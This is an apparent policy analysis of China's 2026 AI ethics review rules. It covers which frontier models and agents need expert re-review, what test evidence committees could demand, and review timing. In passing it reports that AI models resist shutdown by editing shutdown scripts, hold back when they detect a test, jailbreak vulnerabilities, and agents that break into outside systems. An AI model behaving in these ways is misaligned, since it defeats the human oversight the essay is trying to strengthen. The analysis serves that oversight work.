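| Autonomy entry | 面向存在安全、人身健康风险等场景的具有高度自主能力的自动化决策系统的研发 | Research and development of highly autonomous automated decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety, personal health and the like |

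The human–machine entry matters least for frontier models. The ministry's explanation does not define 人机融合 (the merging of human and machine). The 2023 list has a separate entry for clinical research on brain implants, so the phrase presumably covers something else or something wider, such as a headset that reads brain signals without surgery. A committee would have to stretch the term to include chatbots, because conversation is a weak form of merging, even though a chatbot can strongly influence the emotions of someone who depends on it.

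In Chinese, these entries are identical to entries 5, 6 and 7 of the 2023 list. The industry ministry's 2025 draft had the same three entries, so any differences between the English versions come from the translators. The ministries kept the 2023 wording even though developers had by then moved from chatbots to agents that carry out long tasks by themselves.

The biomedical entries on the 2023 list show that the drafters could have defined AI projects differently. One covers research that puts human stem cells into animal embryos or fetuses and grows them into individuals in an animal's womb. Another covers basic research that alters the genetic material of human germ cells, fertilised eggs or early embryos. Both entries depend on what the scientist does in the laboratory, so a scientist with no application in mind must still go through the second review. An equivalent AI entry might cover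 any training run above a certain amount of computing power, but the list has no such entry.

A project needs expert re-review only if the developer's ethics committee matches it to an entry on the list. Fitting the list's purpose is not enough, although supporters of a wide reading can point to it. Under Article 25 of the 2023 Measures, the list is for emerging activities that may pose relatively large ethical risks, which is a fair description of frontier AI. The ministry's explanation introduces the entries with 主要包括 ("mainly include"), which could suggest that there are others, but this is probably loose wording because the annex has only these three.

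### Words that decide coverage

All three entries end in 研发, "research and development". *新一代人工智能伦理规范* (2021), a set of ethical norms for AI from China's national AI governance expert committee, counts scientific research, technology development and product development as 研发. It treats supply (production, operation and sales) and use as separate activities. These norms do not control the meaning of the 2026 AI Measures, but they are good evidence of how Chinese AI policy uses the word.

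Under that definition, training a frontier model is research and development even if the company never releases it. But running a finished model inside the company looks more like use, and publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) looks more like supply. Either step can sharply raise the danger without anyone developing anything new. If another company downloads the weights and retrains the model to remove its refusals, the retraining probably counts as development.

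In the opinion entry, the word 和 ("and") joins the ability to mobilise people and the ability to guide what they think. Geopolitechs has "and" in its version of the 2026 list, but Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology used "or" when it translated the same entry in the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's 2023 rules. With "or", a model needs expert re-review if it has either ability, whereas with "and" it must have both. Jiang's report mentioned only the ability to shape public opinion, not mobilisation.

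The 2023 list contains evidence for both translations. The drafters wrote 或 ("or") between animal embryos and fetuses, so they could have used it in the opinion entry too. But they wrote 和 ("and") between fertilised eggs and early embryo cells in the entry on human heredity, and nobody would conclude that a scientist must alter all the listed cells before needing a second review. The more natural reading of the opinion entry is still that it requires both abilities, because the drafters repeated the word for "ability" (能力) after each one. The choice hardly matters for a frontier chat model, because a system that can write persuasive messages to millions of people can probably both rally them and shape their views. It could matter for a simple tool for organising volunteers, which might only be able to rally people.

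The autonomy entry starts with 面向, which means "for" or "directed at". Unlike the developer of a driverless ambulance, a company that builds a general-purpose agent may have no dangerous setting in mind, even if a customer later connects the agent to a chemical plant. If 面向 refers to the developer's aim, the customer's decision does not put the original project on the list, although adapting the agent for the plant may be a separate listed project.

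The risks to safety and personal health are followed by 等, "and the like", which both English translations omit. The word lets a committee count similar risks, such as serious damage to property, but the entry still requires a setting with such risks. The word for safety, 安全, may widen the entry more, because it also means security, including network security. A setting with 安全 risks could therefore be a computer network that attackers might get into, which matters for software agents.

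### Two readings of the autonomy entry

On a narrow reading, the autonomy entry covers systems built for an identified dangerous setting that make decisions there by themselves, such as systems for driving vehicles, emergency triage and controlling industrial plants. The best evidence for this reading is the word 面向 ("aimed at"). If every capable agent counted because someone might use it in a dangerous setting, the drafters would have had no reason to mention settings.

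The rest of the 2026 AI Measures fits this reading. Applicants describe the expected field of application and the intended users, and Article 6 encourages methods for assessing ethical risk by application setting. Official guidance also tends to cover one field at a time. The science ministry's *人工智能医学影像研究伦理指引*, for instance, covers only AI in medical imaging, from basic algorithm research to clinical validation. A company working in a named field can look up the relevant guidance before it starts, but this doesn't help a company whose general-purpose model isn't tied to a field.

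The Personal Information Protection Law's definition of automated decision-making is a poor guide to what this entry covers. A lawyer might use it to narrow the entry further, since the law is one of the statutes under which officials can punish violations of the Measures. The law defines automated decision-making as using a program to analyse a person's habits, interests, finances, health or credit and then make a decision. Applied strictly, this would exclude most industrial controllers and the driving software of a car. It is hard to believe the drafters wanted that when they wrote about risks to safety.

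On a broad reading, the entry covers any highly autonomous system that could foreseeably act where mistakes endanger people. The best argument for this reading is that the list is meant for projects with large risks, and a more general agent can operate in a greater number of dangerous settings. The narrow reading fits that purpose poorly, because it would require expert re-review for software that runs one boiler but not for an agent that could run every boiler in the city, if the agent's plan does not mention boilers.

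Some commentary supports the broad reading, but none of it is a legal interpretation. 王 (2026) wrote in *防风险，AI要有伦理边界*, a commentary in a magazine that Xinhua runs for the Party's publicity department, that people should treat AI's ethical risks more carefully as AI becomes more autonomous and enters more deeply into the workings of society. 王 was discussing AI ethics in general. GMT8 Press's summary of the tasks in the May 2026 pilot programme describes expert re-review as being for "high-risk" AI activities, which also sounds wider than three entries.

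The industry ministry's April explanation repeats the autonomy entry without defining how much autonomy is "high" or which settings count. The science ministry's guidance on intelligent robots, written by the AI subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission and released on 30 November 2026, is slightly more specific. According to China Central Television's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (2026), the guidance's examples of high autonomy are continuous learning and a robot's ability to adapt its own behaviour strategies. Under the guidance, developers of such robots should pay close attention to whether learning weakens supervision. They should also set up a dedicated system of human oversight, fix the boundary between the robot's decisions and people's, and specify the points at which a person must confirm an action.

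This guidance treats autonomy as a property of the machine, wherever it works, which supports the broad reading. But it is about robots and does not interpret the re-review list. *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引* (2026), in People's Daily, reports that it is only for reference. Its examples also fit software poorly. Many agents built on language models can work alone for hours, but their weights do not change after training, so they learn nothing permanently. A committee that took continuous learning from the guidance as its test might decide that such an agent is not highly autonomous.

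The narrow reading fits the wording of the entry better, although the broad one better fits its purpose. Ethics committees will probably adopt the narrow reading for now. Under Article 5 of the 2023 Measures, an organisation's own committee judges whether a project is on the list, and a broad reading would subject the organisation to a second review and more frequent checks. The industry ministry and its partner departments could change this by publishing an interpretation under Article 36. Provinces can also write detailed rules under Article 34, so a company might face different readings in different provinces.

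### Five test projects

The following conclusions assume that the work takes place in mainland China and that the ethics committee applies the rules in good faith. They are legal analysis of hypothetical projects, not reports of actual decisions.

Article 2 applies when a company trains a large general-purpose model without having decided what to do with it. Training is technology development, and a model that can write, persuade and program may affect public order in several ways. Article 2 does not require the developer to intend the harm or even to plan the application.

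The model probably needs expert re-review under the opinion entry too. That entry covers algorithmic models as well as applications and systems, so a model can qualify before anyone builds a product with it. Whether it qualifies depends on what it can do, not on what the company wants it for. The entry probably applies even if the company plans to keep the model in-house, because the drafters would have gained little by adding models to applications and systems if only systems with an audience counted. The company could still reasonably object that mobilisation depends on reach, so a model without an audience cannot mobilise anyone. The autonomy entry does not apply on the narrow reading, since the model has no setting and does not yet make decisions for anyone.

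A **coding agent with network access** writes and runs software, installs packages and connects to outside servers. Article 2 probably applies, because an agent that can reach other people's systems can damage them. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed this is possible. A committee could still regard a programming tool as an everyday risk and give it a simplified review.

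It is doubtful whether the agent needs expert re-review. The opinion entry is a poor fit because the agent produces code, not political messages, although the underlying model might qualify separately. The agent chooses and carries out its own steps, so it could plausibly be described as "highly autonomous" and a "decision-making system", but it is less clear that its setting meets the autonomy entry. If 安全 includes network security, the open internet is a setting with security risks, and the entry could apply. On the narrow reading, the setting is ordinary software development, which endangers nobody. An agent designed to maintain a hospital's servers would be much easier to place on the list.

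Suppose a company develops a model to help biologists plan experiments, and the model could also give someone real help in producing a biological weapon. Article 2 applies because the work may bring risks to life and health, and the article doesn't limit these to risks created by intended users. But the application only has to assess risks from the technology's expected use. A committee could therefore approve the project as an ordinary research tool without learning about the danger that brings it within Article 2.

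A specialised model that explains how to make or modify a known pathogen is not on the re-review list unless it can also influence public opinion. It is not an automated decision-making system, even on a broad reading of "settings", because it answers questions and leaves the decisions to the user. The 2023 biomedical entries do not cover it either. They cover the synthesis of new species, human stem cells in animal embryos, changes to human heredity and clinical research on brain implants. If a general chat model had the same abilities, the opinion entry might bring it before outside experts, but a specialised model with a few hundred laboratory users would not go to them.

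**An agent that does AI research inside its developer.** The company builds an agent that designs experiments, writes training code and tests the results to improve the company's next model. The agent has no outside customers. Article 2 probably applies, but less certainly than for the biology model, because most of the harm would come through the models that the agent helps to create. A committee would see a reason for review if it regards loss of control as an ethical risk, but might not if it is guided by discrimination and emotional dependence, the risks that Xinhua gave as reasons for the pilot programme.

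Each AI experiment that the agent carries out is itself research, and if it may pose ethical risks, a person in charge should apply for review. But the procedure assumes a project with a leader and a plan, so it is poorly suited to an agent that starts hundreds of experiments a week and chooses each one based on the last.

The agent probably does not need expert re-review. It has no obvious influence on opinion, and although it is highly autonomous and makes decisions, it works in a data centre. Supporters of the broad reading could answer that an agent able to escape from the data centre creates a security risk. But the entry concerns settings in which risks exist (存在), and here the risk comes from the agent, not the setting. The same objection applies to the coding agent, but less strongly, because the internet already contains vulnerable systems and attackers.

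**An automated controller for a power grid.** A grid company develops a system that reroutes electricity and disconnects users when part of the network fails. Article 2 clearly applies, since a blackout can endanger hospital patients and disrupt public order. The project also needs expert re-review under either reading of the autonomy entry, provided the system acts without waiting for an operator and is autonomous enough to qualify.

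Both conditions leave some room for argument. A controller that only recommends steps to an engineer does not make the final decision. A relay that cuts a line at a fixed current acts by itself, but it follows a single rule, so it is hard to call highly autonomous. A controller that works out its own response to an unfamiliar fault is a much clearer case, and a small program trained only on grid data would qualify just as well as a frontier model.

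| Project | First review under Article 2 | Expert re-review | Point that decides the second verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model with no fixed use | Yes | Probably | Ability to influence opinion |
| Coding agent with network access | Probably | Doubtful; yes only on a broad reading | Whether a network is a setting with 安全 risks |
| Model that could help with biological weapons | Yes, if the committee recognises the danger | No, unless it can also influence opinion | It makes no decisions itself |
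| Agent that does AI research in-house | Probably | Probably not | The risk comes from the agent, not the setting |
| Automated power grid controller | Yes | Yes, if it acts alone and is highly autonomous | It is for a dangerous setting |

### General capability and a list of uses

The grid controller is the most likely to need expert re-review, though it may have no frontier capabilities. The biology model could contribute to a far larger disaster, yet outside experts would review it only if it were also good at influencing opinion. This mismatch arises because the ministries' list sorts projects by where people will use a system and how it will affect society, rather than by its general capability.

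Sorting projects by use works well for a system with one job. Reviewers can judge triage software, for example, by looking at emergency departments, patients and doctors. Sorting works less well for a general-purpose model, whose useful skills are harder to separate from its dangerous ones. A model that understands a program well enough to repair a security flaw can often exploit the flaw too, and the developer's plan may truthfully mention only repairs.

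The 2026 AI Measures do not specify where one project ends and the next begins, so a company can also divide its work in a way that keeps the training of the base model, the most important step, out of expert review, even without intending to evade the rules. It might train the base model as one project and then adapt it into a coding tool, a companion and a grid controller in three more. The controller project would go to expert re-review, but by then the base model would already exist, and the experts would be reviewing a plan for controlling the grid.

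The opinion entry partly addresses the problem, because it covers models directly and depends on an ability, but the ability to influence opinion is the wrong one for identifying frontier risk. A fairly simple recommendation algorithm on a popular video platform may influence opinion more than an advanced model for scientific research. A province could therefore re-review many projects under this entry without examining a model that could help with weapons or escape its operators' control.

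Supporters of using ethics review for frontier oversight could reply that the reason a project was listed matters little once experts have the file. This reply has some merit, because Article 29 of the 2023 Measures has the experts check whether the first committee fully assessed the potential ethical risks and lets them examine other matters they consider necessary. They could therefore ask about biological weapons in a project that reached them because of its influence on opinion.

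They may not think to ask. The province picks experts from fields related to the project, along with specialists in areas such as ethics and law. For a project listed because it can influence opinion, specialists in media or online content are a more obvious choice than experts in pathogens or cyberattacks. Many of the public chat models that best fit the opinion entry may also skip expert re-review, because Article 26 exempts activities that other regulators already supervise.

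## What evidence reviewers ask for and whether it would reveal dangerous capabilities

Even reviewers who think to ask about pathogens or cyberattacks depend on what the developer gives them. Article 12 of the 2026 AI Measures lists the documents a project leader must submit, and Article 15 lists the points a committee should examine. Neither mentions dangerous capabilities, but a determined committee could use both to ask about them, and Chinese researchers have already built some of the tests it would need.

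### The application file

Under the Chinese text of Article 12, the project plan covers the project's background, aims, schedule and funding source, and the institutions and people involved. It also describes the algorithms, the data and how the team obtains it, the testing and evaluation methods, the planned software and hardware, and the expected fields of use and users. The rest of the file is the risk assessment, the plans for monitoring, prevention and emergencies, and the signed promise.

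For a frontier model, the most useful item is 测试评估方法, "testing and evaluation methods". The developer has to describe its methods but not its results, and it can choose the methods freely, so a list of public benchmarks for mathematics and coding would satisfy the wording. Still, if a company plans a coding agent with network access and includes no test of the agent's ability to attack other systems, an informed reviewer can spot the omission before training starts.

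The risk assessment helps less, because it only has to cover the expected application. But a committee can ask for more than the standard file. Article 12 introduces its list with "mainly include", which leaves the list open. The Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology's 2023 Measures, which fill gaps in the 2026 AI Measures, include in their own list any other materials the committee considers necessary. A developer could object that Article 12 leaves no gap to fill, though the word "mainly" weakens that objection. The 2023 Measures also let a committee require the applicant to explain specific issues at its meeting and to provide materials for follow-up reviews. For projects on the re-review list, the body that organises the second review can request further documents too.

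It would help committees to settle their questions in advance, because Article 13 requires a committee that finds an application incomplete to tell the applicant about everything missing at once. Developers may resist handing over test results that contain trade secrets, and results about pathogens are sensitive in themselves. But the 2023 Measures forbid committee members to disclose technical secrets or unpublished information, so confidentiality is a better reason to handle the results carefully than to withhold them.

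### The six criteria

Article 15 has six headings: human well-being, fairness, controllability and trustworthiness, transparency and explainability, traceable responsibility, and privacy. The August 2025 draft had five. It had no separate headings for well-being or privacy, but had one for staff qualifications, which now come under traceable responsibility. Article 15 mostly consists of questions that begin with 是否 ("whether"). Geopolitechs calls the six headings an "operationalized indicator system", which is too generous because an indicator needs something to measure and a scale to measure it on.

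The heading closest to frontier risk is 可控可信, controllability and trustworthiness. Under it, the robustness question is whether a model or system can cope with open environments, extreme situations and interference. Engineers often use "robustness" to mean ordinary reliability, such as a car's ability to recognise a pedestrian in fog, but interference could also include deliberate attacks, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) or retraining that removes the refusals. On that reading, a committee could ask how much effort it takes to make the model help with a weapon. It could also cite "open environments" to request tests of what an agent does when it can reach outside systems.

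However, robustness alone is an unreliable guide to safety. An agent that finishes its task despite every obstacle is robust, but it may also keep going when an engineer tries to stop it.

The question about human intervention partly corrects for this. Reviewers ask whether users can control, guide and intervene in the basic operation of the model or system. A committee could test this by giving an agent a long task, ordering it to stop halfway, and checking that it stops without tampering with the shutdown script. TC260's Framework 3.0 reports that models have failed such tests, so a committee would have an official reason to ask for one. But the question covers only "basic" operation, so a developer could argue that a stop button that works in normal use is enough.

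Because the criterion concerns control by users (使用者), it fits loss of control better than catastrophic misuse. The users of an in-house research agent are the developer's own engineers, and reviewers need to know whether those engineers can stop it. But a terrorist with an account is also a user, and a model that obeys every instruction is fully under that user's control. To address misuse, a committee would have to use the robustness question or the well-being heading, under which reviewers weigh a project's risks against its benefits.

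The last part of the controllability heading in Article 15 has reviewers check only whether the developer has drawn up plans for continuous monitoring and for emergencies. The industry ministry's explanation of the Measures adds that reviewers should check whether the plans for risk control and emergencies are scientifically sound and workable. They could use TC260's September 2025 emergency guidelines for generative AI services as a template. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes these guidelines, which sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity and recommend automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

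Zhang and colleagues want developers to go further and adopt frontier safety policies. A developer would announce how it will test for dangerous capabilities, which results will trigger stricter safeguards, and what those safeguards will be. All of this would fit into the prevention and emergency plans that Article 12 already requires.

Two other headings could help reveal dangerous capabilities. Under transparency, reviewers examine whether the developer reasonably discloses potential risks, which could include bad test results. Under traceable responsibility, they check for logs detailed enough to show what happened at each stage. These could let a reviewer reconstruct how an agent behaved during a test instead of relying on a one-line summary.

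None of this is compulsory. Articles 12 and 15 don't specify any dangerous-capability evaluation, threshold or pass mark. A committee could require a hundred shutdown tests or accept a paragraph of assurances, and it would comply either way. Chinese regulators do set numerical pass marks in the content tests for generative AI filing. Article 4 of the 2026 AI Measures provides for AI ethics standards, which could eventually set pass marks for ethics review too.

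### Yellow lines and red lines

A voluntary Chinese framework already contains much of what Article 15 lacks. Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It is separate from TC260's Framework and covers cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research and development, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. Of these, only persuasion has a close counterpart on the re-review list, in the entry on public opinion.

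In each area, a red line marks an intolerable risk and a yellow line gives early warning. A model below the yellow line is in a green zone, where routine deployment and monitoring are enough. In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen safeguards and control deployment. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both. The yellow line comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which proposes keeping safety in step with capability by requiring only basic tests for models below the line and more rigorous assurance for those above it. An ethics committee could use the same division to avoid burdening small projects with tests meant for the largest models.

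One of the biological red lines is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Zhang and colleagues say the tests for it include two benchmarks, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. WMDP-Bio has multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. LAB-Bench covers practical research skills, such as finding mistakes in laboratory protocols and working with DNA sequences.

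A committee applying this line to the biology model from the previous section could ask the developer to run both benchmarks on a version without refusals and compare the scores with those of trained biologists. Low scores on both would suggest that the model lacks the relevant knowledge, provided the testers got its best performance. A high score on WMDP-Bio alone would show that the model has dangerous knowledge, some of which a determined person could find in the scientific literature. High scores on both would be more worrying, because the model could also help with the practical problems that often stop beginners.

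Even then, the committee could not conclude that the model had crossed the red line, because the line concerns what people can do with a model's help and neither benchmark involves a person using it. But two high scores would be a good reason to treat the model as in the yellow zone and to ask for a study with novices.

Someone would also have to decide how much a model may lower barriers, and for whom. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) identifies a lack of precision in AI risk thresholds generally. Phrases such as "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons point to the right concern but lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. Two honest committees could therefore put the same model in different zones based on the same scores.

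The Shanghai framework also partly addresses the lack of test results in plans written before training. It recommends that developers predict a model's capabilities from scaling laws, which relate performance to the computing power and data used in training. These predictions can miss abilities that appear suddenly, but a committee could compare a written forecast with the finished model's scores. A large gap would be a good reason to reopen the review.

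Work on this approach has continued. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), the February update to the laboratory's risk analysis, covers cyber offence, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, and proposes ways to reduce the risks. In November 2026, Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which covers models whose weights anyone can download. Three of its eight contributors came from Z.AI, so at least one leading Chinese developer has helped to write rules of this kind.

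### What Chinese evaluators have measured

In Shanghai AI Laboratory's first tests under its framework, every recent frontier model fell into the green or yellow zone in every area. Concordia AI has since tracked how such risks change over time through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which publishes risk indices for models from 15 developers in four areas: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

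*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* presents the first results, from the third quarter of 2025. Over the previous year, the highest index reached by any model rose by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. A 50% higher index does not mean that a disaster is 50% more likely. The indices for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low, while those for the Chinese DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families rose early and then fell in cyber offence. The falls suggest that developers can reduce the measured risk even as they release newer models.

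Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in May that, by the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety had stagnated. A committee that checked only whether a model refuses dangerous requests would therefore see the improvement but miss the stagnation. This is a strong reason to request shutdown and autonomy tests separately from refusal tests.

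Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Changes to the platform may explain part of the increase, so it does not show that models became several times more dangerous within months. A committee could still ask a developer for more evidence when its model crosses a threshold.

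The government also tests models through the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. In a report published in November 2025, CAICT evaluated 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen. According to Zhang and colleagues, it found two to be high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could generate complete attack code. This comes close to measuring catastrophic misuse, because it depends on what an unskilled person can do with the model.

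CAICT went further in February 2026 with version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes a new "frontier safety" category that covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Companies sign up for CAICT's assessments themselves. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT invited them to register models for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish results.

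A second benchmark, from a research centre led by the industry ministry, is much less useful for assessing frontier risks. In July 2026 the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark for generative AI. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists its six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The centre plans to combine human oversight with stress tests and fuzzing, which uses software to feed a system many unusual inputs. Its aims include reducing hallucinations, data leaks and jailbreaks.

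Several of these dimensions match headings in Article 15, so ethics committees may find the benchmark convenient. But none tests for weapons knowledge, self-replication or resistance to shutdown. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. China's 2025 national standard for generative AI services also has 31 risk categories, ranging from content safety to reliability, so the centre may have started from that standard. If committees adopted this benchmark and ignored CAICT's, they could collect a lot of test data and still learn little about dangerous capabilities.

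Tests of what a model writes can also miss what it does. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) put nine models into simulated offices where they could read and change files. A simulated user began with harmless requests and later made a dangerous one. The researchers counted a failure only if the model left a file in an unsafe state, whatever it said in its reply. The dangerous requests succeeded 44.4% of the time overall and 93.3% of the time in loss-of-control scenarios. They succeeded more than 80% of the time overall with Seed 2.0 Lite, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance.

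These failures show why a committee should test the whole agent, including its tools and permissions. They don't show that the models wanted to escape control, since a user asked for each dangerous change. In another test, different control software cut a GPT model's failure rate to 3.8%, but the model also did less of its legitimate work. An agent that does almost nothing can get an excellent safety score, so reviewers need to see how well it performed ordinary tasks in the same test. Article 15 refers to systems as well as models, which gives reviewers a basis for requesting this evidence.

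### A specimen evidence file

The table is an illustration, not an official form. It assumes that a company has trained a general-purpose model, uses it internally as an agent and may later release it. The last column lists provisions that a committee could cite, though some would apply only if read broadly.

| Subject | Evidence from the developer | Possible legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Capabilities predicted before training, with the finished model's results beside them | Testing methods, Article 12 (2026); follow-up materials, Article 19 (2023) |
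| Biological misuse | WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench scores without refusals; a novice study if they approach expert scores | Risks and benefits, Article 15 (2026); other necessary materials, Article 9 (2023) |
| Cyber misuse | Attacks completed by the model alone, and by untrained people with its help | Same as for biological misuse |
| Safeguards | Time and money that a hostile test team needed to defeat the refusals | Robustness, Article 15 (2026) |
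| Shutdown | Records of interrupted tasks, including some where the agent could edit the shutdown script | User intervention, Article 15 (2026) |
| Autonomy | Attempts to copy itself, obtain resources or leave an isolated test environment | Open environments, Article 15 (2026) |
| Holding back | Results with and without clues that the model is under test | Other necessary content, Article 15 (2023) |
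| Response plan | Results that will trigger a pause, fixed in advance, and the person who must order it | Prevention and emergency plans, Article 12 (2026) |
| Test records | Full logs, failed runs, tools, computing budget and the testers' employers | Log management, Article 15 (2026) |

In December 2024, 17 Chinese AI companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed voluntary safety commitments that already cover part of this work. Zhang and colleagues report that the companies pledged to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including with red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. A July 2025 update added assessment of misuse in "frontier fields". A committee at one of these companies could present much of the specimen as a request for proof that the company was keeping its commitments.

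The novice study and the hostile test team would probably cost the most, and a small laboratory could reasonably object to paying for either before its model showed any warning signs. A committee could start with the benchmarks and the shutdown test, and ask for the rest if the model came near a yellow line.

### Whether developers' own tests can be trusted

This evidence is open to objection because it comes from a company that wants approval. The company chooses the tests, the version of the model and how hard to try to draw out its capabilities. The first report from Concordia AI's platform criticizes developers' self-assessments for lacking both common standards and independent verification.

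Honest testers can get the answer wrong too. The simplest safety argument in *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* is that a model cannot do what a catastrophe would require. METR, an American organisation that evaluates frontier models, relied mainly on this argument for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR found that the model had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person about two hours and 40 minutes, far below what autonomous AI research or escape would need. But testers may underestimate a model if they give it poor prompts or too few tools, and the argument becomes harder to sustain as models improve. The cases in Framework 3.0 suggest that a model might also hold back when it detects a test, in which case a dangerous model could pass even if everyone at the company is honest.

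The objection is much weaker when a developer's own tests produce an alarming result, because the developer has little reason to invent evidence that its model resists shutdown or helps novices make pathogens. A committee could therefore act on such a result, but treat a reassuring one as provisional until someone else had tried to refute it.

Article 47 of the 2023 Measures lets authorities punish an organisation that obtains ethics approval through fraud, which would presumably include falsifying test scores. It would be much harder to use against a company that ran an easy test and reported the result truthfully.

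Outside checks would help more. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a review of Anthropic's own assessment of the risks from automated research and an evaluation that METR ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before deployment. A Chinese ethics committee could arrange a similar review under Article 14 of the 2026 AI Measures, which allows it to invite disinterested experts to examine the file but not to vote. To get a separate evaluation, the committee could ask the developer to send the model to CAICT. A certificate would apply only to the version CAICT tested, so the developer would need another test after retraining the model or giving it powerful new tools.

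Unlike most outside evaluators, an ethics committee can also request results that the company has never published. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyber offence without disclosing the results. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and Alibaba were among the four companies, out of nine, that did not answer a safety survey from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. A company can ignore such a survey with few consequences, but its own ethics committee could withhold approval until it received the results.

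## When review takes place and whether it can stop a project

A committee that withholds approval until it sees test results has leverage only while the developer needs that approval. Under the 2026 AI Measures, every project they cover needs approval once, before work starts. Later checks depend on a schedule, on what the project leader reports and on the committee's own initiative, and a frontier model can change a lot between checks.

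### The clock

Under Article 13, the committee first decides whether to accept the application and which procedure to use, based on how likely and serious the ethical risks are and how urgent the matter is. This step has no deadline. Article 16 then gives the committee 30 days from acceptance to make its first review decision, so a committee that finds the testing plan incomplete can ask for more information before the 30 days begin. It can also extend the 30 days if the case is complex or material is missing. It must name the new deadline, but the Measures don't limit how long the extension can be.

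An applicant who objects to the decision has three working days to appeal to the same committee. If the committee finds the appeal well founded, it must decide again within seven working days, which is very little time to re-examine the test results of a large model. The 2023 Measures set no time limits for appeals.

For projects on the re-review list, the province or ministry has another 30 days after receiving the application. The committee then makes its final decision, again with no deadline. A listed project can therefore pass both reviews in about two months if nobody asks for more documents. A developer that applies while still preparing its data may face no delay.

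The 2026 AI Measures do not specify a majority, so the 2023 rule presumably applies, and two-thirds of the members present must agree to a review decision. At a meeting of five, that means four votes. A three-to-two split produces no decision, so a new project cannot start. Neither text makes clear whether the same majority applies to suspensions. If it does, a three-to-two vote to suspend a running project would fail, and the project could continue.

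### Changing or stopping a running project

In a follow-up review, the committee checks whether the team is following its plan and risk controls, and whether the risks may be changing. Under Article 17, it can also suspend or terminate the work "when necessary" (必要时). The Chinese wording is broader than the reading in Geopolitechs, which links this power to a change in risk conditions. A committee could suspend a project over something it missed in the first review, even if the project had not changed.

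The intervals of 12 months, or six for listed projects, are upper limits, so a committee could check a model every month or after each stage of training.

Developers regularly save copies of the unfinished model during training, and neither set of Measures covers what happens to these copies after a project ends. A committee could therefore terminate a project and still leave the company with a usable model on its servers. To prevent this, the committee could ask the developer to include deletion or locked storage of the copies in the emergency plan before work starts.

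Between follow-ups, the committee relies on the project leader, who must promptly identify and report changes in ethical risk, although Article 17 sets no deadline in days. The 2023 Measures linked this duty to causes such as a change in the plan or in outside circumstances. Article 17 improves on them by applying whatever the cause, which matters for AI because a model can acquire a dangerous ability while its developers follow the plan exactly.

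The consequences of a report depend on whether the project is on the re-review list. For an unlisted project, the committee weighs the risks and benefits, recommends continuing or pausing, and holds a new review if it thinks one is necessary. For a listed project, Article 25 requires both a new review and a new expert re-review once the risks undergo a major change (重大变化). The industry ministry's explanation repeats this duty without giving an example of a major change. In either case, the team does not have to stop work while the reviewers deliberate unless the committee orders a suspension.

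The science ministry's November guidance on robots also treats major changes as a reason for extra care, as it does high autonomy. According to China Central Television, it asks developers to ensure that people can pause, adjust or terminate a robot's operation when necessary. Such a mechanism would help a committee enforce a suspension, but the guidance is about stopping the robot, and a company can install a reliable stop button and still continue the project that produced it.

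Small changes can go through the simplified procedure in Articles 19 and 20. The chair picks two or more members to review the change, and they must refer it to a full meeting if they reach a negative view, have doubts or disagree. This is sensible for a new completion date or a replacement dataset of the same kind. A minor change qualifies if it does not increase the ratio of risk to benefit, but that test is harder to apply to a frontier model. A longer training run might make a model twice as useful and twice as dangerous, leaving the ratio unchanged. To send that change to a full meeting, the committee would have to argue that it was not "minor".

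Follow-up reviews also qualify for the simplified procedure if the project has had no major adjustments. Two members could therefore check a model that had surprised its developers, if the project's plan had not changed. They would have to refer it upwards if they noticed what had surprised the developers and had doubts about it.

### Emergency review

The emergency procedure in Article 27 is for approving urgent work quickly, not for responding to AI accidents. Committees must prepare it for public emergencies and similar situations, and should normally finish an emergency review within 72 hours. If the project needs expert re-review, the committee should normally finish its own part within 36 hours. Under the 2023 Measures, the experts' time counts towards the 72 hours, so if that rule still applies, the experts have the remaining 36 hours.

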